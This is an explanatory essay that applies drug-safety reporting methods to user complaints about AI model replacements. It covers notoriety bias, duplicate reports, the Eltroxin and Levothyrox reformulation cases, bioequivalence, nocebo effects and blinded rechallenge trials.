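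They concluded that over-reporting due to notoriety bias doesn't exist in FAERS. Their results don't support such a broad claim, because they also found that a few alerts had a strong and immediate effect. The overall result hides those few alerts, as the median did in the study with sham alerts. Cutroneo and colleagues say more cautiously that recent studies have downgraded the importance of notoriety bias for detecting signals. The French and American results are consistent if most alerts attract little notice and a few change reporting drastically.

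A high ratio that follows publicity may still reflect a real effect. Accounts of suicidal men who had taken finasteride began to appear in 2012. Researchers who searched VigiBase in 2019 found an ROR of 1.63 for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and 2.06 among men who took the drug for hair loss. They found no such signal among older men with enlarged prostates. Reports became more common after 2012, and the researchers couldn't tell whether publicity had inflated the ratio or younger men were more vulnerable.

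In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) confirmed suicidal thoughts as a side effect of finasteride tablets. According to EMA's *Finasteride- and dutasteride-containing medicinal products*, the agency considered clinical trials, published studies, information from patients and their relatives, and 313 reported cases that its reviewers judged possibly or probably related to finasteride. It compared those cases with an estimated 270 million patient-years of use, but said it couldn't estimate how often the side effect occurs.

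### Safeguards

The most direct protection against notoriety bias is to analyse the complaints that arrived before the publicity. In the example of model X, this gives an ROR of 1.0. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend tracking the ratio over time alongside warnings and lawsuits, because a sudden jump can mean either a new problem or a change in reporting. There are fewer of these early complaints, and they can't be used to judge a change the developer made later. If a model update and a campaign began in the same week, there is no period after the update that is free of the campaign's influence. The developer can then only compare results with and without the complaints whose senders say they were encouraged to complain.

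The next step is to remove duplicates. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million FAERS records and discarded nearly 3.4 million, or 16%, by keeping one record for each case number. This method catches later versions of the same report, but it misses separate reports of the same event with different case numbers.

It also misses separate reports that are not independent. In VigiBase, 886 reports linked the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Of these, 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. That combination appeared only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think a single court case probably produced the cluster. After they removed every report with all seven complaints, 67 reports remained against 97 expected, and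 the signal disappeared.

AI developers will see the same pattern when a user group supplies a template. If 180 people paste the same paragraph, deleting 179 of the posts as duplicates would be wrong because each came from a different person. But the posts are weak evidence that each person noticed the same thing without prompting. The developer can remove repeat posts by the same person, then run the analysis with and without the copied text.

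Changing the comparison group shows whether a result depends on an unsuitable comparison. In the full VigiBase data, stroke was reported with insulin more often than expected, with 167 reports against 114 expected. But diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke, and among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, stroke was reported with insulin less often than expected, with 81 reports against 166. A developer could similarly compare a companion model only with other companion models.

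A narrower comparison can also create errors. Reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, numbered 70 against 23 expected, but only 33 against 36 when the researchers compared it with other leukaemia treatments. The excess may have come from the leukaemia, or the narrower group may have masked a real effect, because several common leukaemia drugs are associated with anaemia. Keeping only serious reports removed the signal for heart failure with the cancer drug pembrolizumab, even though its damage to the heart is well established. Restricting the comparison to one area of medicine is meant to reduce false alarms, but *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* notes that similar restrictions in vaccine studies caused analysts to miss more real effects. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower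 groups as a check, giving reasons for each choice in advance.

Someone also has to read the cases, because the ratios give a two-line complaint the same weight as a detailed account in which the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. VigiBase contains 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema for lanadelumab, a drug that treats this inherited swelling disorder, against 0.6 expected. The drug can't have caused a disease its patients were born with, so staff had probably entered the reason for treatment as a side effect, though some reports may describe flare-ups. The equivalent mistake with a chatbot would be to record "depression" as an effect when the user had mentioned it as the reason for talking to the chatbot.

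Another example concerns bisphosphonates, drugs that strengthen bone, and the death of bone in the jaw. The raw ROR was 3,448. Researchers read the reports and found only 86 that didn't mention some other risk factor. On the most sceptical assumption about bias, the ratio fell to 87, which is still very high, so the concern remained.

Good cases can also support a signal when the ratio doesn't. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight with montelukast, an asthma drug, fewer than the 37 expected. But the Uppsala centre identified the reaction as a signal in 2009, based on 16 cases from eight countries. In 15, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after stopping it, and in two of those the reaction returned when they took it again. For AI models, reports from a few users who kept dated notes and compared two versions without knowing which was which could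 be more informative than several hundred identical posts.

Finally, anyone who publishes such a ratio should explain how they got it. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes the READUS-PV guideline. Through a series of surveys, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 14 items to report in an article and four more for its abstract. Researchers have to explain why they did the analysis, how they defined cases and chose the comparison group, how they processed the data, and whether they reviewed individual reports. They must also present all the results, discuss the likely biases and state whether others can obtain the data and code.

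A checklist is needed because more than 75% of published analyses left out details that readers need to understand or repeat them, such as the threshold or the comparison group, and more than 66% over-interpreted their findings, for example by treating a ratio as a risk. READUS-PV covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still use a bad method. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it. Still, when a developer publishes its comparison group and threshold before seeing the results, outsiders can notice if it later changes them to make a complaint disappear.

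### Why social media posts suit these ratios badly

Complaints on social media are easy to collect, but they don't fit the two-by-two table. Every record in a drug database is a report of a suspected effect that someone sent to a known place, whereas on a social platform the analyst has to decide which posts count. A search for posts that call model X "cold" will find complaints for *a* but miss the other complaints about model X, which belong in *b*. The ratio can't be calculated without *b* and *d*. A wider search brings in jokes, praise, news and arguments about other people's complaints, and the ratio will depend on how the analyst sorts them.

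One person can also post many times. If the original 20 people with sleep complaints about model X each posted ten times, *a* would be 200 and the ROR would be 10, as in the campaign, even though no one else was affected. Reposts and copied wording inflate the count further. A platform that promotes popular posts also shows people other users' complaints before they write their own.

Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, tested established screening methods on Twitter and Facebook posts about a broad range of drugs. They recommended against relying on social media for such screening at the expense of other monitoring. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies published since 2017, considers this conclusion seriously weakened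 because the software recognised side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then. Current language models can sort posts far more accurately, but better sorting won't show how many separate people wrote the posts or whether they wrote independently.

Caster and colleagues did see a use for social media in areas that ordinary reports cover poorly, such as drugs taken during pregnancy. A developer could similarly use posts to learn about an effect that its form doesn't mention. It could then add a question about that effect and invite the people who posted to send a full report.

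## Reports after a product is reformulated: the Eltroxin and Levothyrox cases

The effect of publicity on reports is hardest to allow for when the product has actually changed. This happened twice with levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take every day, usually for life. In New Zealand in 2007 and in France in 2017, the manufacturer changed the tablet's other ingredients but not the hormone. Almost everyone had to switch because no other brand was available. Patients who had felt well for years then reported exhaustion, headaches and depression.

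These are the drug cases most like the replacement of an AI model such as GPT-4o, because the new version is meant to do the same job as the old one and users who dislike it can't go back. But a developer that has kept a snapshot could restore the old model, whereas the maker of the New Zealand tablet had stopped producing the old formulation.

The margin between too little and too much levothyroxine is narrow, so small differences in absorption can matter. Doctors set the dose by measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when a patient gets too little of the drug and falls when they get too much. Doctors can therefore use a blood test to check part of what patients report.

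### Eltroxin in New Zealand

About 70,000 New Zealanders took Eltroxin, made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). According to *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, by the country's drug regulator, Medsafe, GSK wanted a more stable tablet that it could sell worldwide. The new version contained the same hormone from the same Austrian factory, but most of the excipients (inactive ingredients) were different. The 100-microgram tablet changed from yellow to white. Tablets of both strengths lost the line for halving them, so some patients had to take whole tablets on alternate days. Distribution began in mid-2007, but pharmacies used up their old stock first, so many patients didn't switch until the end of the year or early 2008.

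The national reporting centre, CARM, had received only 14 reports about thyroxine since 1973. The first report about the new tablet came in October 2007, and by mid-June 2008 there were 43. Newspapers and television then covered the story. bpac, which publishes advice for New Zealand doctors, counted 462 reports by 4 August, 419 of them received after the coverage began. Medsafe's *Media Conference Information* (2008) put the total in early September at about 1% of patients.

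| Date in 2008 | Total reports about the new Eltroxin |
|---|---|
| Mid-June, before most media coverage | 43 |
| 8 July | 294 |
| 4 August | 462 |
| 2 September | 746 |
| 31 December | 1,384 |

Reports were also more common where there was more media coverage. CARM analysed 294 reports for the July edition of Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*. Thinly populated Southland had 54 of them, while Auckland, the most populous region, had 37. CARM thought the local newspaper was the likely reason for Southland's high count.

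In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues measured the effect of three television stories by comparing daily reports in the month before and the month after each story.

| Television story | Median reports per day, month before | Median reports per day, month after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

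The first two increases were statistically significant, but the third was not. After the first story, reports increased more for symptoms the programme had mentioned, and after the second, they increased significantly only for those symptoms. After the third, reports increased for one of the two symptoms mentioned. The baseline also rose from one story to the next, so many of the people inclined to report had probably already done so before the later stories.

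CARM's staff read the reports, were less inclined to blame the media, and concluded that there was a real problem. By the end of August they had received 663 reports, 622 of them after the media coverage. In the September edition of Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, they noted that the accounts generally lacked the stock phrases they would expect from people repeating what they had heard. Patients described similar symptoms in their own words, some at great length. Many said they had not suspected the tablets at first because they had taken the same dose for years, and some had paid for brain scans or stomach examinations before making the connection.

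Different wording is good evidence that people were not copying a template, but it doesn't show that they formed their suspicions independently. Someone who learns from television that Eltroxin may cause eye pain will still describe the pain in her own words. Accounts of a long search for a cause are more persuasive, since they suggest that the symptoms came before the suspicion. But most patients gave these accounts after the publicity, when they already blamed the new formulation.

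Dechallenge and rechallenge gave some support to CARM's view. In 92 reports, patients improved after stopping the new tablet or switching to another product, and in 30 the symptoms returned when they took it again. Both patterns were most noticeable for allergic and stomach symptoms, which had also begun within days. But these patients knew which tablet they were taking, so expectation could have produced the same result.

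A few reports documented a shortage of thyroid hormone after the switch, and some patients recovered after their doctors raised the dose in small steps. Medsafe's *Minutes of the 135th Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee Meeting* (2008) record that most of the blood test results sent with recent reports were normal, though some patients had markedly raised TSH. Others had moved away from their usual level but stayed within the normal range. A shortage of hormone could explain tiredness and weight gain in some patients, but nobody could explain the eye pain and blurred vision.

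Officials sounded more certain in public than in committee. The minutes record that the hormone specialists Medsafe consulted could not explain the range of side effects, and that the patients they had seen had normal TSH. In material prepared for journalists the same day, Medsafe said the specialists thought the reactions were most likely due to patients absorbing less hormone. Medsafe may have been summarising different parts of the specialists' advice, but it gave journalists only the simpler explanation.

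Laboratory tests found no contamination, and every batch met the standard. An independent laboratory measured the new tablets at 91.9% to 100.0% of the labelled dose and three batches of the old ones at 97.7% to 100.0%. The permitted range was 90% to 110%, so a patient could have moved from a full-strength batch to one about 8% weaker with both batches within the range.

### Was it a health scare or better reporting?

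Researchers disagree about what the surge in New Zealand means. In *Thyroxine* (2009), a medical journal article, Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described it as a health scare. A pharmacist who had campaigned for the patients replied that officials had dismissed seriously ill people by telling them it was all in their minds. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (2018), Dew, Gardner and colleagues argue that the media corrected the usual under-reporting by telling patients what to look for and where to report it.

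Dew and colleagues are right that the earlier count of 14 reports in over 30 years was implausibly low for a drug that tens of thousands of people took. But a higher reporting fraction doesn't show that the tablet caused what people reported.

Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore also had the new tablet but saw no similar increase. However, the committee noted that patients in Germany and the Netherlands could choose other brands, and that reactions there might have gone unreported. Victoria University of Wellington's *the problem with new drugs on the market* (2018) argues that New Zealand was more likely to notice a problem because it subsidised only one brand.

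Denmark later provided a better comparison because Eltroxin was the only levothyroxine sold there too. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual report* for 2009 records 998 reports after GSK changed the tablet, 80% of them from patients. Reports increased considerably after a newspaper covered the subject in May. The tablets passed laboratory tests, but the agency thought that slightly different absorption could explain most of the symptoms. It also thought that the media had probably affected the number of reports. The Danish reports make it less likely that a purely local scare explains those in New Zealand. They can't separate the effect of the new tablet from the effect of having no alternative, since patients in both countries were in the same position.

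Medsafe gave provisional approval to two other brands on 23 October 2008, for new patients and for those who couldn't tolerate their existing brand. Monthly reports about Eltroxin fell from 492 in September to 21 in November. The new brands may have contributed to the fall, but media interest was fading at the same time. In Denmark, reports began to decline in late autumn, before a second brand arrived at the end of December (Fliers, Demeneix and colleagues, 2018, *European Thyroid Association (ETA) and Thyroid Federation International (TFI) Joint Position Statement*). By June 2009 about 80% of New Zealand's thyroxine patients were taking the new Eltroxin, and many of them had gone back to it. Most patients evidently tolerated the new tablet, but a large minority took something else once they could.

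### Levothyrox in France

The French reformulation was meant to improve the drug. The French regulator, ANSM, asked the manufacturer, Merck, to keep the amount of hormone in Levothyrox between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose throughout its shelf life. The agency explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *No fraud, no conspiracy, no error* (2017) that the new tablets would vary less from batch to batch and as they aged. Merck replaced the lactose in the tablet with mannitol, and pharmacies began to supply the new version in late March 2017.

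By the end of November, the national database held 17,310 reports. ANSM's *Point d'actualité sur le Levothyrox et les autres médicaments* (2018) calculates that 0.75% of the 2.3 million people taking the drug had reported a problem. From mid-September onwards, patients themselves sent 90% of the reports. The agency found no new type of side effect, but called the frequency unexpected. Merck had also received about 18,000 reports directly, and nobody knew how many were duplicates. If none were, the share of patients who had reported a problem would be about 1.5%.

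The manufacturer's own analysis, *Comparison of Safety Profiles of the New and Old Formulations of Levothyroxine* (Wémeau, Lehnert and colleagues, 2021), compared reports about the old tablet from March 2015 onwards with reports about the new one from March 2017 onwards. There were 295 reports for the old tablet and 42,775 for the new, about 145 times as many. The number of patients had hardly changed, but we can't tell from the counts how much of the increase came from more frequent symptoms rather than more frequent reporting.

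The symptoms seem to have started before the publicity, which is one argument against blaming the publicity for them. Rivière (2018), in *New LEVOTHYROX FORMULA*, points out that the dates patients gave for their first symptoms peaked in June and July, while most reports entered the database in September, after the media crisis had begun. The dates also fit the switch to the new formula, because half of the effects began within about a month of it.

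But the patients supplied those dates afterwards, when they knew roughly when the tablets had changed. A different-looking tablet or a pharmacist's warning can also make people expect trouble, so a nocebo effect can occur without a television programme.

The blood tests are limited evidence about what caused the symptoms. Only 1,745 reports had enough detail to analyse. TSH was normal in 67% of them, high in 23% and low in 10%. ANSM concluded that the switch might have upset some patients' thyroid balance. But it is not unusual for about a third of levothyroxine patients to have abnormal TSH. The New Zealand committee's minutes cite surveys in which 40% to 48% were getting too much or too little of the drug. Symptoms were also much the same whether TSH was high, low or normal, which would be surprising if a wrong dose were the main cause.

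### What happened to two million patients

In a reply to the New Zealand article, Roger Weeks, who chaired a charity that collects data from doctors' records, wrote that regulators should study those records as well as check that a manufacturer had followed the rules. France did something similar with its national health insurance data, in a study launched by ANSM. EPI-PHARE's *Impact of Levothyrox formulation change on health and healthcare use in France* (2019) gives the results.

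The researchers randomly divided everyone aged 18 to 85 who had taken Levothyrox in 2016 or 2017 into two groups, so that nobody could appear on both sides of the comparison. From one group they took patients who started the new tablet between April and June 2017. They matched each with a patient from the other group who had taken the old tablet in 2016, based on social characteristics, details of the thyroid treatment and the date the pharmacy supplied the drug. This gave 1,037,553 pairs. They followed patients on the old tablet to the end of 2016 and patients on the new one to the end of 2017, for 7.5 months on average.

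| Outcome | New tablet in 2017 compared with old tablet in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Hospitalization for any cause | 5% lower risk (95% interval: 4% to 6% lower) |
| Death | 2% lower risk (6% lower to 2% higher) |
| Sick leave of at least seven days, patients under 65 | 2% higher risk (1% to 4% higher) |
| Visits to doctors outside hospital | 6.20 per patient, up from 6.08 |

The calendar year determined which tablet people took, so this was not a randomised trial despite the random division. Anything else that differed between 2016 and 2017 could affect the results. As a check, the researchers looked at people taking tablets for diabetes, whose sick leave rose by a similar amount. The new Levothyrox therefore probably didn't cause the increase among its users. It is also unlikely to have caused the fall in hospitalisation, since two years can easily differ by a few per cent.

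The rise in doctor visits is harder to dismiss. Only visits to general practitioners and hormone specialists increased, and only from August to October. The average increase was 0.12 visits per patient, or about 125,000 extra visits across the 2017 group. The timing matches the public alarm better than it matches the June and July peak in symptoms. Patients may have waited before seeing a doctor, or gone for a blood test because the news worried them. They also renewed prescriptions for psychiatric and some other long-term drugs slightly more often.

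The study is strong evidence against a large increase in serious illness, but much weaker evidence about whether a small group felt ill without being hospitalized. If one patient in 200 had become exhausted and made two extra visits to a doctor, the average would have risen by only 0.01 visits per patient, far less than the actual increase. Insurance records also don't show whether someone who kept working felt well.

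### Equal on average, different for individuals

Before a regulator approves a changed tablet, the company normally has to show that it is bioequivalent to the old one, meaning that the body absorbs the drug to about the same extent and at about the same rate. Researchers give volunteers both tablets at different times, measure the drug in their blood, and calculate the ratio of the average results for the two tablets. For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval around this ratio must lie between 80% and 125%.

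In the Eltroxin trial, 36 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 40 each took one large dose of each tablet. After subtracting the hormone the volunteers' bodies made naturally, the researchers found that total absorption from the new tablet was about 5% lower, with an interval of 82% to 98%. The peak level was about 12% lower, and its interval of 77% to 89% fell partly outside the limits. Medsafe accepted this because levothyroxine stays in the body for so long that peak levels matter little. The trial compared the new tablet with a European version of Eltroxin that New Zealand had approved in 1981, not with the Canadian-made tablet that patients were taking. New Zealand's rules allowed this indirect comparison, but it didn't measure the effect of the switch patients actually made.

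Some patients may still notice a difference when a new tablet passes such a test. bpac told doctors that up to 5% of patients might notice a stronger or weaker effect from a bioequivalent tablet. Medsafe, however, uses 5% for the chance that the test passes two tablets that are not equivalent. The test compares averages, so it can't show what share of patients will notice a difference. That share depends partly on patients' TSH levels before the switch. bpac explains that a patient in the middle of the normal TSH range could probably absorb 15% to 20% more or less of the drug and stay within the range, while one near the edge might not.

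The French trial was larger, with 204 healthy volunteers, and the two tablets met its stricter limits of 90% to 111%. In *Levothyrox New and Old Formulations*, Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data. They calculated a separate ratio for each volunteer, and more than half of these ratios fell outside the limits that the average had met. They argued that the trial therefore couldn't guarantee that an individual patient could switch safely.

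Critics, including scientists at Merck, replied that the limits apply to the average and that individual ratios vary widely even when the tablets are the same. The amount a person is measured to absorb varies from day to day because of digestion and measurement error. Each volunteer took each tablet only once, so a ratio of 120% could mean that the person absorbs the new tablet differently or that the two days differed.

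The variance of the individual ratios, measured on a logarithmic scale, shows the problem:

variance of the observed ratios = *D*² + 2*W*²

Here *D* measures lasting differences in how people respond to the two tablets, and *W* measures the variation in one person from dose to dose, assuming it is the same for both tablets. The trial gives only the total. In the two invented cases below, the tablets are equal on average and the total is the same in both.

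| | Variation from dose to dose (*W*) | Lasting differences between people (*D*) | Volunteers outside 90–111% in one comparison | People whose long-run ratio is really outside 90–111% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Case 2 | 10.6% | 15% | 62% | 48% |

In the first case, everyone can switch without trouble. In the second, almost half of patients absorb a noticeably different amount of the drug for as long as they take the new tablet. The French trial couldn't distinguish these cases, so the finding about more than half the volunteers doesn't show that half of patients were harmed. But Concordet and colleagues were right that the trial had not ruled out lasting differences. To measure them, researchers would have to give each person each tablet at least twice.

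The same problem arises when a developer reports that a new model scores as well as the old one. Suppose 90% of users find the new model 3 points better on some scale and 10% find it 20 points worse. The average rises by 0.7 points, but one user in ten has good reason to complain. A developer with snapshots of both versions can repeat the comparison often enough to see which differences persist.

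### How much could the nocebo effect explain?

A nocebo effect probably accounts for some of the symptoms in both countries. Tiredness, headache and poor sleep are common, and patients could tell from the tablet's appearance or the news that something had changed. Faasse and colleagues found a link between the symptoms covered on television and those in later reports, which is consistent with a nocebo effect. But the link could also arise without expectation producing the symptoms. Some viewers may have already had a symptom and only connected it with the tablets, correctly or not, after seeing the programme. Others may have listed a symptom on the form because the programme made it seem relevant.

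Patients in New Zealand reacted similarly when they switched to a generic version of venlafaxine, the antidepressant for which reports jumped during television coverage. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that reports rose less after newspaper coverage, to an average of 25.5 a month.

Expectation is a poor explanation for a TSH level far outside the normal range, or for a swollen face. A British case also shows why it is dangerous to assume that complaints after a switch are imaginary. In 2012 the MHRA, the British drug regulator, suspended a levothyroxine tablet made by Teva after patients who switched to it reported that it worked less well. Some patients' TSH was no longer under control. MHRA's *Teva levothyroxine questions and answers* describes laboratory tests that suggested, but didn't prove, that the tablet might release the hormone differently.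 According to MHRA's *Suspension of the Teva marketing authorisation for Levothyroxine 100 microgram tablets*, investigators later identified changes in the grade or source of its ingredients as a possible cause. Teva reformulated the tablet, and in 2016 the regulator's advisers agreed that it could return.

Nocebo symptoms need a different remedy, because adjusting the dose won't help. Likewise, adjusting the model won't help if a user finds a chatbot colder only because they read that the developer had replaced it. A blinded comparison can test whether the user can tell the old and new versions apart, but calling the complaint a nocebo effect before running one is only a guess. Claude Pigement, a non-executive vice-president of ANSM, criticised prominent professors for using the nocebo effect as a "simplistic solution".

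### Toxicity, suffering and the handling of the switch

The public arguments treated three questions as one: whether the new tablet was toxic, whether some people suffered, and whether the companies and regulators handled the switch badly. Based on the evidence, the answer is not the same for all three.

Neither tablet appears to have been toxic to patients in general. Tests found the right ingredients, and the French cohort showed no increase in hospitalization or death. ANSM examined 19 reported deaths and did not establish a link with the new formula in any of them, but couldn't formally rule one out because details were missing. Some patients may still have been allergic to an excipient, and New Zealand's dechallenge and rechallenge reports provide some evidence of this.

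Some people did suffer, though nobody knows how many or how often the tablet was the cause. In France, symptoms had improved in 20% of the reported cases, especially among patients who changed brand. A Dutch study gives a better idea of what a forced switch can do because it didn't rely on complaints. Fliers and colleagues describe how a shortage made 350,000 patients change to another brand of levothyroxine in 2016 and 2017. Among patients on higher doses, 53% then had blood tests that indicated too much hormone, clearly more than before. In a questionnaire, 30% of patients had more health problems than before the switch, but 25% had fewer. A reporting system would have received reports from some of the patients who got worse but almost none from those who improved.

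The handling of the switch is the clearest failure, particularly in France. GSK wrote to New Zealand's doctors and pharmacists twice before the change, but the public got no direct notice until newspaper advertisements ran a year later, after the complaints. The health ministry asked the MHRA for an independent review. Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* reports that the MHRA found Medsafe had acted appropriately but suggested some improvements to its procedures. In France, doctors and pharmacists were instructed to inform patients but didn't always do so, and the new box looked so much like the old one that people could miss the change. The French authorities temporarily allowed the old formula back and brought in other brands, but only from autumn 2017, and supplies ran short.

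French courts ruled on the failure to inform patients without having to decide whether the tablet was toxic. A court in Lyon rejected the claims of more than 4,000 patients in 2019. In June 2020 the appeal court found Merck at fault for not telling patients clearly about the changed composition, and awarded €1,000 each to more than 3,300 of them for the distress this caused. France's highest civil court upheld that decision in March 2022. A company can therefore owe people compensation for the way it changed a product, even if the new version is as good as the old one.

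Fliers and colleagues recommend that manufacturers plan a reformulation with patient organisations and start monitoring as soon as it takes effect. They also advise a blood test six weeks after the switch. A developer replacing a model could similarly survey a random sample of users before the change and again six weeks later. The sample would include people who prefer the new version.

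## Testing whether a model change caused what users describe

A survey can show how many people feel worse after a model change, but some of them would have felt worse anyway. Finding out whether the change was responsible requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Drug reviewers make a rough version of this comparison when they assess a single case, and researchers make it more rigorously in blinded experiments.

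### Scoring a single case

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, has ten questions about a suspected drug reaction. Answers can add or subtract points, and "don't know" scores 0. The scale rates the drug as a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

The table shows scores for two cases. The cancer patient comes from *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients*, a review of people who developed a painful inflammatory disease during treatment. The chatbot user is the invented woman whose sleep got worse two days after an update.

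| Question | Yes | No | Cancer patient | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it begin after the person took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when they stopped, or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when they started again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
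| Did it also appear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the person reacted similarly before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **1** |

The update barely qualifies as a possible cause of the woman's poor sleep, because her employer had just changed her shifts and returning to the old version for a week didn't help. If her shifts had stayed the same, and her sleep had recovered with the old version and worsened again with the new one, her case would have scored 7, the same as the cancer patient's.

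The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses categories instead of points. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a drug is an "unlikely" cause if the timing makes a link improbable. If the timing is reasonable, the drug is a "possible" cause when something else could explain the event and a "probable" one when nothing else does. The woman's case would again be "possible".

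Both methods make reviewers ask the same questions about every case, but often nobody knows the answers. In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, an Ethiopian study from 2025, researchers scored 52 suspected reactions. In 54% of cases, they didn't know whether the reaction had improved after the patient stopped the drug, and in about 80% they didn't know whether it had returned when the patient took the drug again. They rated the drug's role as possible in 33 cases and doubtful in 18.

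The Naranjo scale also gives two points if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, even if the patient knew they were taking it. A patient who expects the reaction may feel it for that reason alone, as could have happened with the new Eltroxin tablets in New Zealand.

### When an anecdote is enough

Some cases are convincing without any scoring. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented report can establish:

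- The drug forms a deposit in the body, such as a kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug.
- The injury has a location or pattern that only the drug could explain, such as tissue damage where a cancer drug leaked from a vein.
- A controlled test reproduces the damage, as when skin reacts to a drug under ultraviolet light but not to the drug or the light alone.
- An infection comes from the same organism as the one in a live vaccine or a contaminated batch.

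None of these depends on the patient's memory or on how many other people report the same thing. But if a kidney stone contains only a little of the drug, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. And a single case, even if it is certain, doesn't show how often the reaction happens, which takes a larger study. Hauben worked for Pfizer, which makes some of the drugs in the article's examples.

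For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a transcript. It can prove that the chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, but not that the user stopped for that reason. No test comparable to chemical analysis of a kidney stone can connect a conversation with a month of poor sleep.

Most anecdotes are less decisive. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) checked how many suspicions from 1963 had held up after 18 years. Of 52 first reports of possible reactions in four medical journals, 47 were essentially anecdotes. In 14 of these, causality was not in doubt, for example because the reaction came immediately after a dose. Another 14 had good supporting evidence at the time, usually a positive rechallenge (the reaction returned when the drug was given again) or a known action of the drug. The remaining 19 were doubtful, and later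 evidence confirmed only seven of them.

Altogether, 35 of the 47 anecdotes were right, or 74%. But nearly two-thirds of the doubtful ones remained unconfirmed, and Venning argued that regulators should not act on such reports until someone had verified them. Some of the unconfirmed suspicions may still have been true. Eight of them concerned rare conditions, and if a drug very seldom causes such a condition, nobody may see a second case. The other four concerned problems that are common even without the drug, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill, so more anecdotes couldn't confirm them.

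These percentages come from doctors' letters to journals and don't transfer to users' posts, but the difference between well-supported and doubtful reports probably does. A post saying "I feel worse since the update" resembles the hair loss reports, because many people feel worse in any given month.

A suspicion may also remain unconfirmed because nobody investigated it. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, searched for follow-up studies of 56 suspected reactions that researchers had detected with disproportionality statistics, and found none. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV*, traced how researchers had verified 18 important reactions and found that the most useful uncontrolled evidence was rechallenge and a link between dose and effect.

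### What a blinded rechallenge can show

Most people who start taking statins to lower their cholesterol stop, usually because of side effects such as muscle pain. Yet in blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants, these symptoms were no more common with statins than with a placebo. To investigate this contradiction, the SAMSON trial enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*).

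Each participant received 12 bottles, one per month. Four contained a statin, four contained identical-looking placebo tablets and four were empty, in random order. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were which. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app every day, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

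| Type of month | Average symptom score (95% interval) | Months in which participants stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 (4.7–11.3) | |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1–18.7) | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0–19.6) | 46 of 213 |

Taking tablets roughly doubled the symptoms, but it made little difference whether the tablets contained a statin. The researchers divided the increase on placebo by the increase on the statin:

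(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

On average, about 90% of the extra symptoms people had with the statin also appeared with the placebo. The small difference between statin and placebo could easily be due to chance.

The participants had been right that they felt worse when they took statins. More than a third stopped at least one placebo month early because their symptoms were intolerable. The symptoms were real, but for most of them the main cause was expecting side effects. Six months after the trial, having seen their own results, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again. Another 18 had stayed off them because of side effects.

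SAMSON also showed why patients' own experiments can mislead them. When participants stopped taking tablets, their symptoms fell by more than half within three days 55% of the time, and this happened at least as often with the placebo as with the statin. People also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so they're likely to improve after stopping and get worse after restarting even if the drug does nothing. Similarly, a user who goes back to an old model when they feel worst could feel better afterwards even if the model change had no effect on them.

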